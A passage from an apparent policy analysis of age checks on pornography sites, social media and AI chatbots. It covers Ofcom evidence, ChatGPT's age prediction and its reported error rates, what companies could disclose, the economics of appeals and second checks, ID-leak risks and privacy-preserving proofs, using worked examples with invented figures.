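Movement between websites can also reduce the benefit of correctly rejecting minors. In Ofcom's tracking study, 8% of the children visited a pornography service within a 28-day period. About half of these visited only services with age checks, while the others visited at least one without. One 14-year-old boy had visited one pornography service in an earlier phase of the study and visited 25 in this phase, after checks had begun. Similarly, a teenager who dislikes the teen version of one chatbot could move to one that doesn't check ages, and the first company's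 gate would then have done very little to protect him.

### What the checks cost providers

Ofcom estimated the average price per check for each service that bought age checks from another company. The median was about £0.06, and every estimate was below £0.30. Most services that reported set-up costs put them in the tens of thousands of pounds.

At £0.06 each, second checks for 1,000 adults who failed the first would cost about £60. This weakens the argument that operators won't pay for a second method, at least for large companies. The main drawback of a second check is probably the inconvenience and loss of privacy for the user, which Ofcom's prices don't include.

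Small services may find the costs harder to bear, especially free websites that earn little from each visitor. Companies that build their own software can spend far more, and some reported worldwide running costs of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ofcom notes that these sums seemed small compared with the companies' turnover. The figures are incomplete because many companies couldn't separate the cost of age checks from their other spending.

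Lost revenue seems to be a bigger obstacle than the price of the checks. Five service providers linked a fall in revenue to the fall in users. The risk of losing revenue gives companies a reason to make their checks quick and easy to pass, which could help adults but also let in more minors.

### What a count of closed accounts could show

Under a rule like Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, a regulator can count the accounts that platforms close. A large number would show that the platforms had acted, but not that they had closed the right accounts or most of the accounts held by under-16s.

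If platforms close a million accounts, some children may have had three accounts each, some accounts may have been unused for years, and others may belong to people over 16. To estimate false accepts, the regulator would also need to know how many under-16s still have an account, which it could learn by surveying children, including those the platforms had missed. To estimate false rejects, it would need to check the ages of a random sample of people whose accounts were closed. Counting only those who complained would miss a 17-year-old who opened a new account instead.

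Independent researchers can test whether platforms apply the checks at all by opening accounts and behaving like children. If a platform never challenges such an account, its checks have a gap. But a few dozen test accounts can't show how many real children get through, because they may behave differently from the testers and may have years of activity for the software to analyze.

### What live evidence and laboratory tests each miss

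A company's own live data can be misleading, as the dating services show. All four used face checks to keep out minors. Of the people who completed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18, through user reports and automated detection. But 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the duties took effect.

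The two figures are compatible if the services rarely notice the minors they let in. Suppose 100,000 people pass a check and 2,000 of them are minors. If the service later finds one in 50 of those minors, it will identify 40, or 0.04% of everyone who passed, when the true share is 2%.

The 12% is also uncertain. It represents about 14 of 118 teenagers in December, so a real fall of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. A visit doesn't prove that a teenager got past the check, but visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some did. Ofcom says the services have since begun to improve their checks.

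Regulators can also see in live services how companies set up the software they buy. Just under two-thirds of the services that used face estimation had a challenge age, most often 21. The rest had none, or had none for some of the products they used. Without a challenge age, even the best programs in NIST's test would let many 17-year-olds through. A supplier could therefore publish excellent laboratory results for a challenge age of 25 while its customers run the same software with no challenge age.

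A laboratory test can measure false positive and false negative rates for each year of age, because the testers know every participant's age, but it can't show how many adults will refuse a check or how many children will move to a website without one. A 2023 study for the ICO and Ofcom also distinguished a check's accuracy from its overall effectiveness, and found that suitable test data were hard to obtain.

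Most services told Ofcom that they had considered accuracy figures, often from their suppliers' tests. Fewer could show that they had systematically tested their checks in everyday use. If a service verified the ages of a random sample of users and found 200 adults, 30 of whom its check had rejected, its estimated false reject rate would be 15%. The 69 million checks in Ofcom's report can't be used to estimate this rate.

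## What AI companies disclose about their age prediction

OpenAI has explained in some detail how ChatGPT's age prediction works but has published very little about how often it is wrong. It gives neither a false positive rate nor a false negative rate in its January 2026 announcement, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) or on its help page as of 28 November 2026. The only public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

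### How OpenAI describes ChatGPT's age gate

OpenAI started using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and said the EU would follow within weeks. ChatGPT for Teens, the current teen version, launched on 18 August for free and paid personal accounts, with Australia due on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

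Users get the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if the software predicts that they are under 18. The prediction can override the birth date a user entered. But in January OpenAI listed the stated age among the signals the software uses, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 gives it a false signal that the others have to outweigh. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal gets.

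OpenAI says on its help page that an account leaves the teen version if ChatGPT determines that the user is 18 or older. If a prediction is enough for that, the software could correctly classify a 16-year-old as a minor and then, months later, move them to the adult version by mistake.

The policy of defaulting to the teen version predates the software. In October 2025, OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would use the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm someone's age. OpenAI has not disclosed the confidence threshold. Common Sense Media's testers kept the adult version on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, even after saying they were 13. Either the software's estimate that these users were adults met the threshold, or ChatGPT accepts an adult birth date unless other signals strongly contradict it.

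OpenAI acknowledges that its age prediction is "not perfect" and misclassifies some adults. Its help page tells adults how to leave the teen version but has no matching instructions for parents who discover that their teenager has the adult version. This may be because adults complain more. TechRadar found many annoyed adults within days of the January rollout, whereas a teenager who gets the adult version by mistake has little reason to report it.

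The gate classifies accounts rather than individual people. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that an OpenAI executive in India explained in August that a teenager and an adult who share a device can each get the right version if they have separate accounts. But if a girl uses her mother's account, one of them will get the wrong version whatever the software predicts, and a per-account error rate could still count that account as correctly classified.

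OpenAI publishes other figures about teenagers. Since August its system cards, the reports it issues about its models, have included tests of how the models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders with users under 18. These tests measure how well ChatGPT treats teenagers the gate has correctly identified. According to usage figures the company published in October, reported in Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?*, teens spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row.

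Those usage figures may depend on the gate's errors. If OpenAI counts only the accounts it classes as teenagers', it leaves out teenagers who signed up as adults and went undetected, including any who talk to ChatGPT for hours every night. Suppose the software identifies 88 of 100 teenagers, and 2% of those 88 have sessions of over three hours. If 20% of the 12 it missed also do, the true share is about 4%, but the company would report 2%.

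### The 12% figure

The Wall Street Journal's 12% figure appeared in a report on OpenAI's plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, and other outlets repeated it with different qualifications. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the software misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time "at one point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* uses "at times" instead. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, includes neither qualification, which makes the rate sound permanent. "At one point" suggests a single measurement, and the rate may have risen or fallen in later versions.

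OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. In Engadget's account, OpenAI did not dispute the 12% figure, give a newer one, or say which standards it meant. ISO/IEC 27566-1 sets no maximum error rate, and the Age Verification Providers Association proposed limits of 5% or less, well below 12%.

The 12% is hard to judge without knowing the ages of the minors in the test. The table shows two invented gates that both have an average false accept rate of 12%, each tested on equal numbers of minors of every age from 13 to 17.

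| Age | Gate A | Gate B | New York's limit for social media feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 14 | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| 15 | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| 17 | 12% | 35% | 15% |

Gate B is probably the safer of the two, since most of its errors involve minors who are nearly adults. New York's rules don't cover ChatGPT, but they suggest what a regulator would accept. For this mix of ages the limits average 5.6%, so any gate with an average error rate of 12% must exceed at least one. But if nearly all the minors in OpenAI's test were 17, a rate of 12% would be within the limit.

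The test's date, its threshold and the source of the true ages are also unknown. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up would be easy to recognise, because the stated age is one of the signals. A test that included many of them would give a lower error rate than a test of teenagers who claimed to be adults.

The most important missing number is the false reject rate, the share of adults who are given the teen version. OpenAI could have cut the 12% of minors its gate misses to almost nothing by lowering the threshold for classifying a user as a minor, but far more adults would then have been given the teen version. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If a tenth of them are minors, a 12% miss rate means that the gate misses more than 12 million minors, but these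 figures can't be used to estimate how many adults are given the teen version.

| False reject rate | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of everyone in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

If the software wrongly flags 1% of adults as minors, missing 12% of minors might be a reasonable result, given that it uses only account data and chat topics. If it wrongly flags 10% of adults, the gate would restrict more adults than minors and still let millions of minors through.

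### Why 12 million is only a rough estimate

Engadget and The Decoder both combine the 12% error rate with the about 100 million young people who use ChatGPT each week, and conclude that the error could have given millions of minors access to erotic chats. Multiplying the two gives 12 million, but this assumes that the 12% rate applies to all 100 million.

Minors who state their true age get the teen version automatically. Suppose 60 million of the 100 million minors do so, and the software misses 12% of the other 40 million. Then 4.8 million minors get the adult version. If OpenAI instead measured the 12% across all minors, the figure could be 12 million, but the software would then be missing 30% of the minors who claimed to be adults.

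The 100 million figure is also uncertain. Engadget calls these users teens, while The Decoder calls them underage. If the figure covers ages 13 to 19, with equal numbers at each age, only about 71 million are minors, and 12% of them is 8.6 million. If OpenAI counted only the minors its software had identified, the total would be about 114 million and the software would have missed nearly 14 million. A weekly count also understates how many minors get the adult version at some point in a year, because predictions change and different people use ChatGPT each week.

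Even with a correct count of minors in the adult version, we wouldn't know how many would have used it for erotica. Some would never have asked, and it isn't clear that being predicted to be an adult would have been enough to unlock it. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that Altman had promised the feature for verified adults. If every user had needed to show a document, most of the 12% would have failed at that step. On present evidence, it is fair to read the report as implying probably millions of minors in the adult version, but not 12 million minors with access to erotica.

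### What happened to adult mode

Altman announced the plan for "adult mode" on X in October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. At launch, the mode would have allowed erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan, The Decoder reports. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access adult mode.

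In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, planned for the first quarter of the year. It told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time" (quoted in Futurism). Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats first. Staff had worried about unhealthy attachments and exposure of minors, and investors saw little commercial benefit for the risk. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied.

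A false accept therefore does less harm today than it would have with adult mode, even if the error rate is still 12%. If OpenAI revives adult mode, it could keep the current threshold for the account and require a stricter check only for erotica, so that adults who never ask for erotica would not lose the full version.

### What a comparison between companies requires

The same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm on different services, depending on what the adult version contains and what happens to an account after the service flags it. A ranking of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI and Grok by error rate alone could therefore mislead someone choosing between them for a family.

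Thubron contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is known for a "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. If an age gate on such a mode let through 12% of minors, they could see content that ChatGPT refuses to produce even for adults. Grok would need a lower false accept rate than ChatGPT to give minors the same protection.

The right threshold for acting on an age prediction also depends on what a flag does to adults. ChatGPT restricts a flagged account but leaves it open. A chatbot that admits only adults might close the account instead, and a 30-year-old misjudged as a minor could lose two years of saved conversations. Suppose wrongly accepting a minor does 20 units of harm on either service, while wrongly flagging an adult does 1 unit where the account stays open and 10 where it closes. The service that restricts accounts should act when the chance that the user is a minor exceeds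 about 5%, but the one that closes them should wait until it exceeds 33%. The higher threshold will miss more minors, but it is the right choice under these assumptions. The service could do better by restricting the account at 5% and closing it only after stronger evidence.

To compare companies fairly, readers therefore need to know what triggers a check at each company, what a flagged user loses, what an unflagged minor can access, and whether the company acts on a single prediction or waits for several. A company that reviews flagged accounts by hand may make few wrong decisions even if its software often predicts age incorrectly.

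### What a useful disclosure would contain

Companies could publish their error rates in a table with one row for each year of age around the limit. The figures below are invented. In this example, the service gives the teen version to anyone the software can't clearly classify.

| True age | People tested | Wrong answers | No clear answer | Got the wrong version (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
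| 15 | 400 | 20 | 40 | 5% (3–8%) |
| 16 | 400 | 52 | 44 | 13% (10–17%) |
| 17 | 400 | 96 | 48 | 24% (20–28%) |
| 18 | 400 | 120 | 60 | 45% (40–50%) |
| 19 | 400 | 72 | 52 | 31% (27–36%) |
| 30–39 | 400 | 8 | 28 | 9% (7–12%) |

Such a table would let outsiders see problems that an average hides. Here, almost half of the 18-year-olds get the teen version. Among people in their thirties, the software gives a wrong answer for only 8, but another 28 get the teen version because it has too little information about them. Retraining the software to recognise adults better might not help those 28, but asking them early for proof of age could.

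The confidence intervals help readers avoid reading too much into small changes. If next year's test, with 400 new people of each age, found that 20% of the 17-year-olds got the adult version, down from 24% this year, the difference could easily be due to chance. The company should date each table, state the software version and publish a new table after every update that could change the results.

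The company should also say how it chose the people in its test and how it determined their true ages. It should report results separately for minors who gave a false age at sign-up, since the prediction is meant to find them. It should disclose the threshold as a calibrated probability instead of a raw score, so that parents and adult users can work out the cost ratio it implies and debate it.

Results by language would be the most expensive to produce. OpenAI says it publishes educational resources for families in more than 50 languages. Testing 2,000 people aged 16 to 20 in each of 50 languages would take 100,000 people. OpenAI could reasonably start with the most widely used languages and list the others as untested. For smaller groups, such as teachers, it may have to combine results across several years of age to get enough people.

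OpenAI could disclose some useful numbers without running a new test. It knows how many account holders gave an age under 18, how many accounts its software moved to the teen version, and how many of those users then proved that they were adults. Suppose the software moved a million accounts in a quarter and 200,000 of the users passed an age check. If the check is accurate, at least 20% of the moves were mistakes, and the true share is higher because some adults never take the check. OpenAI would also have to disclose how many users could not start a check, since availability varies by account, according to its help page.

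If OpenAI published the number of accounts in the teen version of ChatGPT by country, researchers could compare it with survey estimates, as Ofcom did for social media. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 survey in which 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT when asked about chatbots. OpenAI could publish its count almost immediately.

### Objections from the companies

Disclosing the software's error rates and threshold wouldn't show teenagers how to get past the gate. Knowing that the software misses 24% of 17-year-olds doesn't tell a 17-year-old how to be one of them, and he can't use the threshold because he can't see his own score. OpenAI could reasonably fear that disclosing how much each signal counts would help teenagers. If it revealed that an old account counts strongly as a sign of adulthood, a 14-year-old could borrow or buy one. OpenAI has already named the signals,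 but it could keep their weights secret.

It is harder to decide whether to publish results by language. If a gate missed 15% of minors who write in English and 40% of those who write in Portuguese, a bilingual teenager who knew this could evade it more easily by writing in Portuguese. The company could give such results to an auditor immediately and publish them after a fixed delay. The delay should not depend on fixing the problem, because a company that never fixed it could withhold the results indefinitely.

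Rescorla and Cooper argue that a detection rate for deliberate evasion makes sense only for a specific set of techniques, because some work better than others. They also warn that trying to meet a fixed rate can push services towards more intrusive methods, such as collecting precise locations to spot VPN users. A company whose age gate uses conversations to predict age could disclose the kinds of evasion it tested, such as false birth dates or imitation of adult writing, without giving the exact prompts that worked.

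Measuring error rates can threaten people's privacy, because someone has to collect proof of age and use people's conversations. That is a good reason to use a consenting sample of a few thousand people instead of checking everybody. Publishing the rates poses little risk unless a group is very small. If only three 13-year-olds with a particular disability took part, a published error rate could reveal how the software classified each of them, so the company should withhold results for groups that small.

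Legal liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to stay silent. Plaintiffs already accuse OpenAI of contributing to users' suicides. If it published that it misses 24% of 17-year-olds, a lawyer for a bereaved family could argue that it knew the gate was failing and kept using it. A cautious company may therefore prefer not to measure its error rates at all, which is the worst outcome for users. Silence offers only partial protection, since the 12% figure became public anyway, without the context that might have made it look better. But a company that publishes voluntarily takes on a legal risk that its rivals avoid. A law requiring every large provider to publish the same figures would remove that disadvantage, and it could also prevent honest measurements from being treated as proof of negligence.

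Companies may also say that comparisons would mislead the public, which is true of comparisons between overall rates. Suppose two chatbots use identical software, which fails to identify as minors 2% of 13- to 15-year-olds, 10% of 16-year-olds and 25% of 17-year-olds. If half of the first chatbot's minors are 17, 30% are 16 and the rest are younger, it would report a false accept rate of 16%. If 10% of the second chatbot's minors are 17, 20% are 16 and the rest are younger, it would report 6%. Reporting results by year of age would remove this distortion, but the test sets would still differ unless the companies tested their software on the same people.

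Publishing only one of the two error rates could do harm. Missed minors easily attract headlines, so a company under pressure could lower its threshold for classifying users as minors and report that it misses fewer of them, while millions of adults lost the full version of the service. This is a reason to require both rates in regulators' reports as well as companies'.

### Confidential audits and public certificates

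An independent auditor could examine what a company won't publish by running the current software on people of known age, inspecting the threshold and the weights of the signals, and reporting the main results. Common Sense Media has called for independent evaluation of age detection, according to Mint. OpenAI disputes Common Sense Media's own tests but told Marketplace that it welcomes "rigorous independent evaluation". The two organisations could find out whether they agree in practice by choosing an auditor together and settling the method in advance.

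Control over an audit's results matters more than its source of funding. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from companies whose products it evaluates but keeps editorial control, and it still rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk. An auditor who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weaker position. A contract could let the company delay publication of details that would help people evade the gate, but not of the error rates.

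If an audit report stays private, the public learns only that someone competent has examined the gate. That may be enough to expose a gate that barely works, but it doesn't let parents or adult users judge whether the company has balanced their interests fairly. A pass certificate has the same weakness, because a gate can pass whether it misses 1% of 17-year-olds or 15%.

Rescorla and Cooper asked New York to make certification reports public, with all the data needed for independent evaluation, and to set precise standards for sample sizes. They also pointed out that there isn't enough evidence from live services to set a maximum acceptable share of wrongly rejected users. Published reports would supply that evidence, which regulators could later use to set a limit.

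The best arrangement is probably for companies to publish their false positive and false negative rates by year of age, the threshold, the method and the outcomes of appeals, and to show an auditor how the signals are weighted and the details of successful evasions. OpenAI could begin with ChatGPT's next system card, which already has a place for results about users under 18.

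## Appeals and second checks as ways to reduce the cost of false rejects

An appeal can reduce a lasting false reject to a few minutes of inconvenience. How much it helps depends on how many wrongly rejected adults start an appeal, how many can complete it, and what they have to hand over. Offering appeals also changes where the provider should set the threshold.

### ChatGPT's route back to the adult version

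Suppose age prediction moves a 24-year-old trainee teacher to ChatGPT for Teens because she keeps asking about school biology. She gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. Her account settings show whether ChatGPT treats her as over or under 18. She can't edit her birth date there, but she can select "Verify age", which takes her to Persona.

An adult who wants ChatGPT's teen restrictions removed can verify her age through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a photo of an identity document, or both, depending on her country. The document must be valid, government-issued, and show her name, birth date and face, so an expired passport or a student card isn't accepted. She may cover the document's number before photographing it. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions, though OpenAI warns that this may take a short time. Persona deletes these images within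 seven days.

Verification also ends age prediction for her account, so the software can't misclassify her again. But if Persona's selfie check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, age prediction stops running on his account, and later signs of his age, such as mentions of homework, won't correct the mistake.

Some accounts can't use this route, and OpenAI doesn't say what makes an account eligible. A fault in the mobile apps has shown the "Verify age" button to people who can't use it. OpenAI tells them to try a web browser, where Persona opens only for eligible accounts. Adults who lost the adult version because of a new age prediction can verify at any time, but everyone else has to check whether the option appears. An adult who has had the teen version since opening her account may therefore be unable to verify her age. She can email OpenAI to object, but OpenAI doesn't promise on its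 help page that a person will review her case.

Teenagers who turn 18 can have a similar problem. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the company is gradually introducing automatic moves to the adult version. Until the change reaches their account, new adults have to verify their age, and face checks fail most often for people that age.

### Appeals without a government document

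New York's final rules for social media feeds require at least one appeal method that works without a government-issued ID, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, a summary by a company that sells age checks, adds that users must be able to update their status when they turn 18.

This duty does little for an adult if the appeal fails for the same reason as the first check. A man of 20 who looks 16 could fail a face scan, appeal without a document, and get another face scan. Neither Inside Privacy nor PRIVO mentions a rule that the appeal has to use a different method. Rescorla and Cooper saw a similar weakness in the proposed rules. An operator could comply by offering a document-free check that rejects many adults, and then ask those adults for ID.

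Of the 32 UK services that Ofcom questioned, 15 said their appeals involved customer support or manual review, 15 let users try another age-check method, and two only let them repeat the same one. Three of the four dating services showed most users only a face check and kept photo ID for special cases such as appeals, so a wrongly rejected 19-year-old who had no ID had no other method to try.

### How an appeal changes the threshold

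The basic rule gives a user the teen version when p, the chance that she is a minor, exceeds A/(A + M). An appeal lowers A, the cost of a false reject. Let c be the cost to an adult of trying to prove her age, and q the share of misjudged adults who try but can't. If they all try, the average cost of a false reject becomes

A′ = c + qA

and the provider should use A′ in place of A. If a false reject costs 1, proving one's age costs 0.1 and 15% of adults can't do it, the average cost falls from 1 to 0.25. With a false accept cost of 10, the best threshold falls from 9.1% to 2.4%.

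A low-cost appeal therefore justifies flagging more adults. The table applies these costs to the theory section's invented service, which has 100 minors and 900 adults.

| Policy | Adults flagged | Adults who stay in the teen version | Minors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal, threshold 9.1% | 60 | 60 | 25 | 310 |
| Appeal, threshold 9.1% | 60 | 9 | 25 | 265 |
| Appeal, threshold 2.4% | 437 | 66 | 2 | 129 |

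Lowering the threshold cuts the total cost by half, mainly because the gate catches 23 more minors. But it leaves 66 adults in the teen version, slightly more than when the service had no appeal, and another 371 have to prove their age. Adults who can't prove their age do worst, with about 49% of them getting the teen version under the appeal and lower threshold, compared with about 7% without an appeal.

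The calculation also assumes that every misjudged adult appeals. In the Ipsos poll cited earlier, only 37% of UK adults would prove their age for social media. If 37% appealed here and the others each lost the full 1, the average cost of a false reject would be 0.72 and the best threshold would be 6.7%. A provider that set the threshold at 2.4% anyway would have a total cost of 336, which is higher than if it offered no appeal and left the threshold at 9.1%. The true cost would be lower if most of the adults who don't appeal hardly notice the restrictions. A provider should find out how much the restrictions affect these adults before it lowers the threshold.

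### When minors pass the appeal

Some minors will also appeal, and some of them will succeed. If a share s of flagged minors get the adult version this way, flagging a minor prevents only (1 − s) of the harm, and the rule becomes

p > A′ / [A′ + (1 − s)M]

With the same costs as before, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 3.0% if a fifth of flagged minors pass, and to 4.8% if half do, because flagging then stops fewer minors but causes adults the same trouble.

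An appeal that too many minors pass can be worse than no appeal. In the invented service, the software can flag 98 of the 100 minors, but if a fifth of those pass the appeal, about 22 minors end up with the adult version. The total cost is then 325, compared with 310 for a service with no appeal. Under these assumptions, the appeal is worth offering only if fewer than about 18% of flagged minors pass it.

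Nobody has published that share for a chatbot. In a UK survey reported by Ofcom, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around checks such as face scans and photo ID, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom warns that teenagers may be reluctant to admit to doing this. Those who want the adult version of a chatbot may also try harder than the average teenager. A parent or older sibling can also take the check for them.

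A minor may also pass without cheating because the second check misjudges his age. A face check that barely met New York's limit would accept 15% of 17-year-olds. If a 17-year-old could try two such methods and their errors were independent, his chance of passing at least one would be 28%. Each route that a service adds for adults also gives minors another attempt. Rescorla and Cooper asked New York to require certification reports to include the combined accuracy of all an operator's methods, counting a pass on any of them as a pass. That figure would show how large this effect is.

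A provider could reduce the problem by asking for stronger proof from users whom the first check rated more likely to be minors. Suppose a selfie check accepts 15% of minors. If 100 flagged users each had a 5% chance of being minors and all took the check, it would let in fewer than one minor on average, compared with 13 or 14 if each had a 90% chance. It would make sense to accept a selfie from the first group and ask the second for a document, as long as adults in the second group without a document have another route.

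### What three methods do for an 18-year-old

An 18-year-old woman has a good chance of failing any single check. In the figures that Rescorla and Cooper collected, a face check rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, an email check rejected 18% of women aged 18 to 24, and 15% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no valid photo ID. If these failures are independent, the share of 18-year-old women who fail all three is

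0.53 × 0.18 × 0.15 = 1.4%

Using the email check's 11% failure rate for men gives 0.9%. But the same people may fail several checks, and then the combined failure rate can be as high as 15%, the rate for the best method.

| Overlap between the failures | Stranded per 1,000 women aged 18 |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 14 |
| Everyone without ID also fails the email check | 80 |
| Everyone without ID also fails both other checks | 150 |

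Some overlap is likely. A young woman without a driving licence or passport may also have no loan, phone contract or old shopping account, so an email check would find nothing about her. The face check doesn't rely on such records, so it probably fails for a different set of people. My guess is that the true share is therefore between 1.4% and 8%. The three rates come from an Australian test, a company's white paper and a US survey, and nobody has tried all three methods on the same people.

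The order of the checks affects how much people have to reveal, but not how many fail every check. If the failures are independent and the email check comes first, 18% of these women need to take a selfie and about 10% need to show a document. If the document check comes first, 85% of them show ID, though most of those could have passed one of the other checks.

The photo ID figure comes from Hanmer and Novey's analysis of the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, which Rescorla and Cooper cite. Assuming equal numbers of people at each age, only about 6% of people aged 18 to 29 had no valid ID, so an average over all young adults would hide most of the problem at 18.

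Whether someone has ID today doesn't fully determine whether they can prove their age. Someone who could get a state ID card by taking a morning off work has a cost of proof well above 0.1, but she isn't permanently locked out. A man with a valid licence can't use it if he can't photograph it clearly enough for the software to read.

### What appeal statistics leave out

A company might cite its appeals as evidence that its gate rarely makes mistakes. Suppose two services each flag 1,000 accounts, with the following results.

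| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults among the flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Adults who appeal | 80 | 80 |
| Minors who appeal | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals upheld (all from adults) | 72 | 72 |

Both services can report that 10% of flagged users appealed and 72% of those appeals succeeded, even though 40% of service A's flags were wrong, compared with 10% of service B's. The appeal figures don't reflect this difference because they don't identify the 320 wrongly flagged adults on service A who never appealed.

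The number of appeals and the share that succeed can change even if the software doesn't. If a company hides the appeal button, fewer people appeal, and the gate seems to have improved. If it makes the appeal tedious, mostly adults who are sure of winning will bother, so a larger share of appeals succeeds and the gate seems to have got worse.

Few figures exist on how many people finish an age check. A trade association for dating services told Ofcom that smaller platforms lose more users during age checks because people trust those platforms less, but Ofcom's report gives no rate. It does show which methods people complete. Twelve of the 19 pornography services offered digital identity services, but these made up only 2% of completed checks. One provider offered five methods that didn't include a face check, and 55% of its completed checks used an email address. About eight in ten people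 in Ofcom's survey of pornography users were uncomfortable with credit card checks. A chatbot company could therefore offer several routes and still lose most of its misjudged adults if people dislike every route.

New York's rules should produce better data. Inside Privacy reports that operators must record each month how many users attempted each method and how many of those attempts established an age. A regulator could use these counts to calculate the share of attempts that succeed. That share alone wouldn't distinguish users who gave up when the camera failed from users whose age the software couldn't determine, and it would leave out people who never try.

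### The leak of Discord users' documents

When OpenAI announced its age checks in 2025, it called them a "privacy compromise for adults" that it believed was worthwhile, 404 Media reported. Weeks later, a breach at another company showed the privacy risk of such a compromise. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed an incident involving 5CA, an outside firm that handled its customer service. According to Ofcom, the incident may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which 5CA had used to review age appeals.

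The people at risk had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. Any adults among them whom Discord had misjudged had already been falsely rejected, and appealing may have exposed them to identity theft. Apparently referring to the same incident, the Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that the system wasn't designed for such sensitive data. The association's members compete with support desks for this work, but the point is reasonable. A human reviewer can help someone whose age the software misjudges from their face, but the reviewer needs to see the document, and copies may end up in an ordinary customer complaints system.

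c should include the risk of a leak. Suppose a leaked ID is as bad as 50 false rejects. If one document in 1,000 leaks, c rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the best threshold from 2.4% to 2.9%. If one in 100 leaks, c rises to 0.6 and the best threshold to 7.0%. A low threshold also puts more data at risk. In the invented service, it raised the number of adults with a reason to send proof from 60 to 437.

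Deleting documents sooner limits how many a thief can steal at once. If 1,000 people a day each send a document, a company that keeps documents for seven days, as Persona may do, holds up to 7,000. A company that keeps them for an hour holds about 42. One pornography service told Ofcom that its face-check supplier keeps images and documents for no more than an hour, and a social media service said it had cut its limit from seven days to three.

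New York's final rules let companies either delete or de-identify the information they collect, according to PRIVO. EPIC had argued against allowing de-identification because researchers have often identified people in supposedly anonymous data. A selfie, for example, still shows a face after the name is removed. Rescorla and Cooper asked New York to count encrypted data as deleted once the company has destroyed the key, since nobody could then read it. This protects people much better than removing names, provided no copy of the key survives.

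### Proofs of age that reveal less

A company can't leak a document or face image that stays on the user's device. Two social media services told Ofcom that their face checks run entirely on the user's phone, which sends back only a few details such as the result, the time and the method. The user has to trust the app to work this way.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets someone prove she is over 18 without revealing her birth date or name. In a typical design, a licensing office puts a digitally signed birth date on her phone. When a chatbot service requires proof of age, the phone calculates a short code that it could produce only if it held a genuinely signed birth date at least 18 years in the past. The service checks the code and receives no other information about her.

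| | Face check on the phone | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the service learns | Pass or fail | That the user is over 18 |
| Adults it still fails | Those who look too young | Those without a suitable document or phone |
| How a minor could pass | Altered phone, or an adult's face | An adult's unlocked phone |

Rescorla and Cooper prefer zero-knowledge proofs because they give a company no data to delete, and users can't easily verify a company's promise to delete their data. They asked New York to require operators to offer these proofs once either of the two leading makers of phone operating systems in the state supports them through a public specification. They are more cautious about checks that rely on the device. To stop people from tampering with such checks, a service may have to accept only approved devices, which would shut out adults who use others.

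Neither technique makes the evidence more accurate. A face check on a phone rejects the same 18-year-olds as one on a server, and a proof based on a driving licence doesn't help someone who has no licence. The techniques lower c in the formula but barely change q. If a private proof cut c from 0.1 to 0.02, the average cost of a false reject would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Halving the share of adults who can't prove their age would lower it almost as much, to 0.175.

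Both improvements matter less if most misjudged adults never appeal. When only 37% appeal, the average cost is 0.72, and either improvement would lower it to about 0.69. Raising the appeal rate to 60% would lower the cost to 0.55. Private proofs may therefore help most by persuading more adults to appeal. In Ofcom's survey, almost all the pornography users who had chosen not to prove their age gave a reason related to personal data.

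## Vetting users for tiers with relaxed safeguards

No record can confirm what an applicant intends, so companies that run trust gates check things only loosely related to intent, such as the applicant's identity, employer and account security.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

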